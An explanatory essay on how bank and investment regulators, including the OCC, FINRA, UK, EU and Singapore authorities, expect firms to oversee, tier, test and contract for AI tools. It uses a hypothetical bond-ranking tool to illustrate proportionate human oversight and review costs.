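On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess the systems that SR 26-2 had left out. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term that an October executive order introduced for what American law defines as artificial intelligence. The term covers even ordinary chatbots and drafting tools.

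The OCC groups 16 topics under six pillars. Purpose covers what the system may do, and risk covers the consequences if its output or action is unfit for that purpose. Control means preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions. Oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it. Resilience means being able to contain a failure and recover while important work continues. Assurance is the evidence that the controls keep working.

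The part of the OCC's framework on human oversight is the most useful for practitioners. It distinguishes a person who approves each output before it is used ("in the loop") from one who monitors a system that runs by itself and can step in when needed ("on the loop"). National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* says that in either case the reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system does, or to halt it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the framework's warning against "a nominal click".

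The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has added another condition, incentive. In a response to the board, Shankar S quotes its wording as "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A bond manager may have every right to stop the tool but be reluctant to do so if the fund would then miss its target and nobody would give them credit for avoiding a loss. Shankar S objects that the board sets no threshold, so a firm may be able to claim that its oversight is meaningful without having to demonstrate it.

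The OCC's framework also gives examples of four risk levels, which Crowell & Moring reproduce. The last column below shows where versions of the bond tool might fit and is not from the OCC.

| Tier | Typical features | One of the OCC's examples | A version of the bond tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, hard to reverse, large impact | An agent that makes payments | Sends its own orders to the market |
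| 2, high | Acts directly, or carries great weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting | Ranks bonds, and the manager nearly always follows it |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, reversible | Agent-assisted research | Summarises accounts that an analyst then checks |
| 4, low | No sensitive data, no direct action | General questions from staff | Explains what a bond contract is |

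The same ranking could belong in the second or third tier, depending on how people use it. A firm might put it in the third because a manager approves every trade, and then apply lighter controls. If the manager approves everything without reading it, the firm has reduced its controls because of a review that doesn't take place. The firm should therefore check the override log before choosing a tier. Crowell & Moring's related suggestion is that banks keep records of approvals and interventions that can help show whether the oversight worked.

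According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may weigh seven factors when assigning a tool to a tier, including its autonomy and how reversible its actions are. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework has no compulsory scoring formula or fixed list of controls for each tier. An examiner and a bank could reasonably disagree about which tier the bond tool belongs in.

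The framework adds no requirements for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Departing from it doesn't alone justify a matter requiring attention, which is a formal finding that a bank must fix a problem. Under standards that took effect two days before the framework appeared, the OCC needs an actual breach of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets its test for material financial risk. The framework describes well the conditions practitioners need to oversee a tool, but a bank that ignores it may face no consequences until something has gone badly wrong.

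### Registration, personal liability and the EU's AI Act

Other rules bring in expertise by placing duties on particular people. Since 2017, FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, has required people at its member firms who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. This ensures that developers know some of the rules of the market, but gives traders no say in what the developers build. The requirement also covers only algorithms that generate orders in shares and a few similar securities, so it excludes a tool that just suggests trades in ordinary corporate bonds.

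In Britain, firms must set out what each senior manager is responsible for, and if the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This could help practitioners indirectly by giving executives a reason to read the record of objections. An executive who has left a trader's written warning unanswered for three months will find it hard to argue that they took reasonable steps. The threat of a penalty might also lead executives to discourage people from writing warnings down, but this is harder when the risk function keeps the record, as in the division of powers for the bond tool.

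The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right for overseers. It requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, but this duty doesn't give them a part in the decision.

Few investment tools are high-risk under the Act. In finance, the category covers tools that assess whether individuals can repay credit, except those used to detect fraud, and tools that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not cover choosing bonds for a fund or lending to companies. A loan officer who supervises a consumer credit score will therefore have a legal claim to training and authority that a bond manager will lack. The Act's duties for high-risk tools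 were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Singapore's approach is broader but softer. In November 2025 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including fund managers. Each firm would keep a list of its AI uses and rate them by their impact, their complexity and how heavily the firm relies on them. The guidelines would cover the bond tool, including its explanations. Rating reliance is a good idea because people tend to rely on a tool more as they get used to it. A manager who only glances at a ranking in January may be basing most of the fund's trades on it by December, even though the software hasn't changed.

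None of these rules gives a practitioner in an investment firm the power to stop a tool that only advises. A firm that wants its portfolio managers to have that power has to grant it.

### Tools that the firm did not build

When a firm buys a finished tool, its practitioners may not even learn what target and data the vendor chose, because vendors often keep their code, data and methods secret. SR 26-2 still recommends that banks learn how a vendor's model works, validate it and compare its output with actual results. The firm's practitioners can do much of this, but only if the contract gives them the access they need.

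The most important contract term is probably the one requiring the vendor to give notice of changes. If a vendor can replace the language model without warning, the analysts' tests may no longer apply. National Law Review recommends considering terms on material changes, incident reports, audit rights, use of the firm's data for training, and who pays for errors. The bond fund should also ask for the right to keep using the old version for a month while its analysts rerun their test cases. Practitioners should read the draft contract, because a lawyer may not know that a new source of bond prices is a material change.

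A vendor with 500 customers can't give each one's analysts a veto over its next release, and running old versions for all of them would be expensive. A large bank may still get the terms it wants because the vendor needs its business. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said in 2024 that most of the responsibility for faults fell on the companies using AI, and suggested that AI providers share it, as cloud computing companies do, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

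Small firms usually have to accept the standard contract. An investment adviser with five employees can't negotiate with a large software company and has no independent risk function, but it can test the tool before paying for it. An analyst could check 60 randomly chosen summaries from the tool against the accounts of the companies they describe, which would take 20 hours at 20 minutes each. If none contains a serious error, the adviser can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 summaries without a serious error, or 100 hours, which is probably too much for a firm this small.

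An error rate of 5% might be acceptable if the adviser uses the summaries to decide what to read next, but not if it copies figures from them into letters to clients. A small firm can therefore make up for weak testing by limiting what it uses the tool for. The adviser could also ask someone who doesn't manage the portfolio to do the checking. It could share test results with other customers of the same vendor, because a complaint from twenty small customers is harder to ignore than one from a single firm.

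Supervisors also expect less of smaller banks. Since October 2025 the OCC has promised not to criticise community banks, defined as those with less than $30 billion in assets, solely for how often or how widely they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). This saves the banks work, but outsiders may not notice if a small bank's loan officers have never tested the tool they depend on.

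A small firm's strongest power is to refuse the tool or stop using it. To keep that power, it needs a short contract, its own copy of its data and notes, and staff who can still do the work without the tool. For example, an adviser who has dismissed the only analyst able to read a set of accounts will probably renew the subscription even if the tool's summaries get worse.

### When committees slow down useful tools

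All these powers can delay good tools. A committee that meets once a month can easily take three months to approve a tool, and its members may find it safer to ask for another test than to say yes. Staff who get tired of waiting may start using a public chatbot with no controls.

A firm can estimate what the delay costs. Suppose the bond tool would earn a fund an extra $4 million a year, so a three-month review would cost it $1 million in lost gains. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the tool has a hidden fault that would cost $30 million, and that the review would find half of such faults. On average, the review would prevent a loss of $750,000, which is less than the $1 million it costs. A two-week review that found only a third of the faults would prevent an average loss of $500,000 and cost about $150,000, so the firm should choose the shorter review.

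The longer review becomes worth its extra cost when the tool can do enough harm. If the tool sent its own orders and a fault could cost $200 million, the three-month review would prevent an average loss of $5 million, compared with about $3.3 million for the two-week review. The firm can only guess at these probabilities, but even rough guesses show why the same procedure shouldn't apply to every tool.

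This is the usual reply to the objection, and American supervisors endorse it. In the same speech in 2024, Hsu described AI moving from supplying information to assisting people and then acting for them. He wanted banks to establish controls and clear accountability before each step. The OCC's framework likewise bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, so a simple program that can move money may need stronger controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. SR 26-2 lets a bank do little more than list a model it considers immaterial and monitor whether it becomes more important.

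At the asset manager, a tool that summarises public reports might need one analyst's approval and an entry on a list. The bond-ranking tool would need the full division of powers, but the people involved could decide within two weeks and let one manager use it for a tenth of the fund while testing continued. Only a version that places orders would need the long review.

When oversight scales with risk, developers who want a quick launch have a reason to describe their tool as low-risk. The risk function should therefore assign the tier, and practitioners should be able to challenge it. The tier also needs review whenever the tool gets new permissions because, as Steptoe points out, a change in what an agent is allowed to do can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. If the developers want to connect the bond ranking to the order system, the manager should be able to block that change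 just as they could have blocked the original launch.
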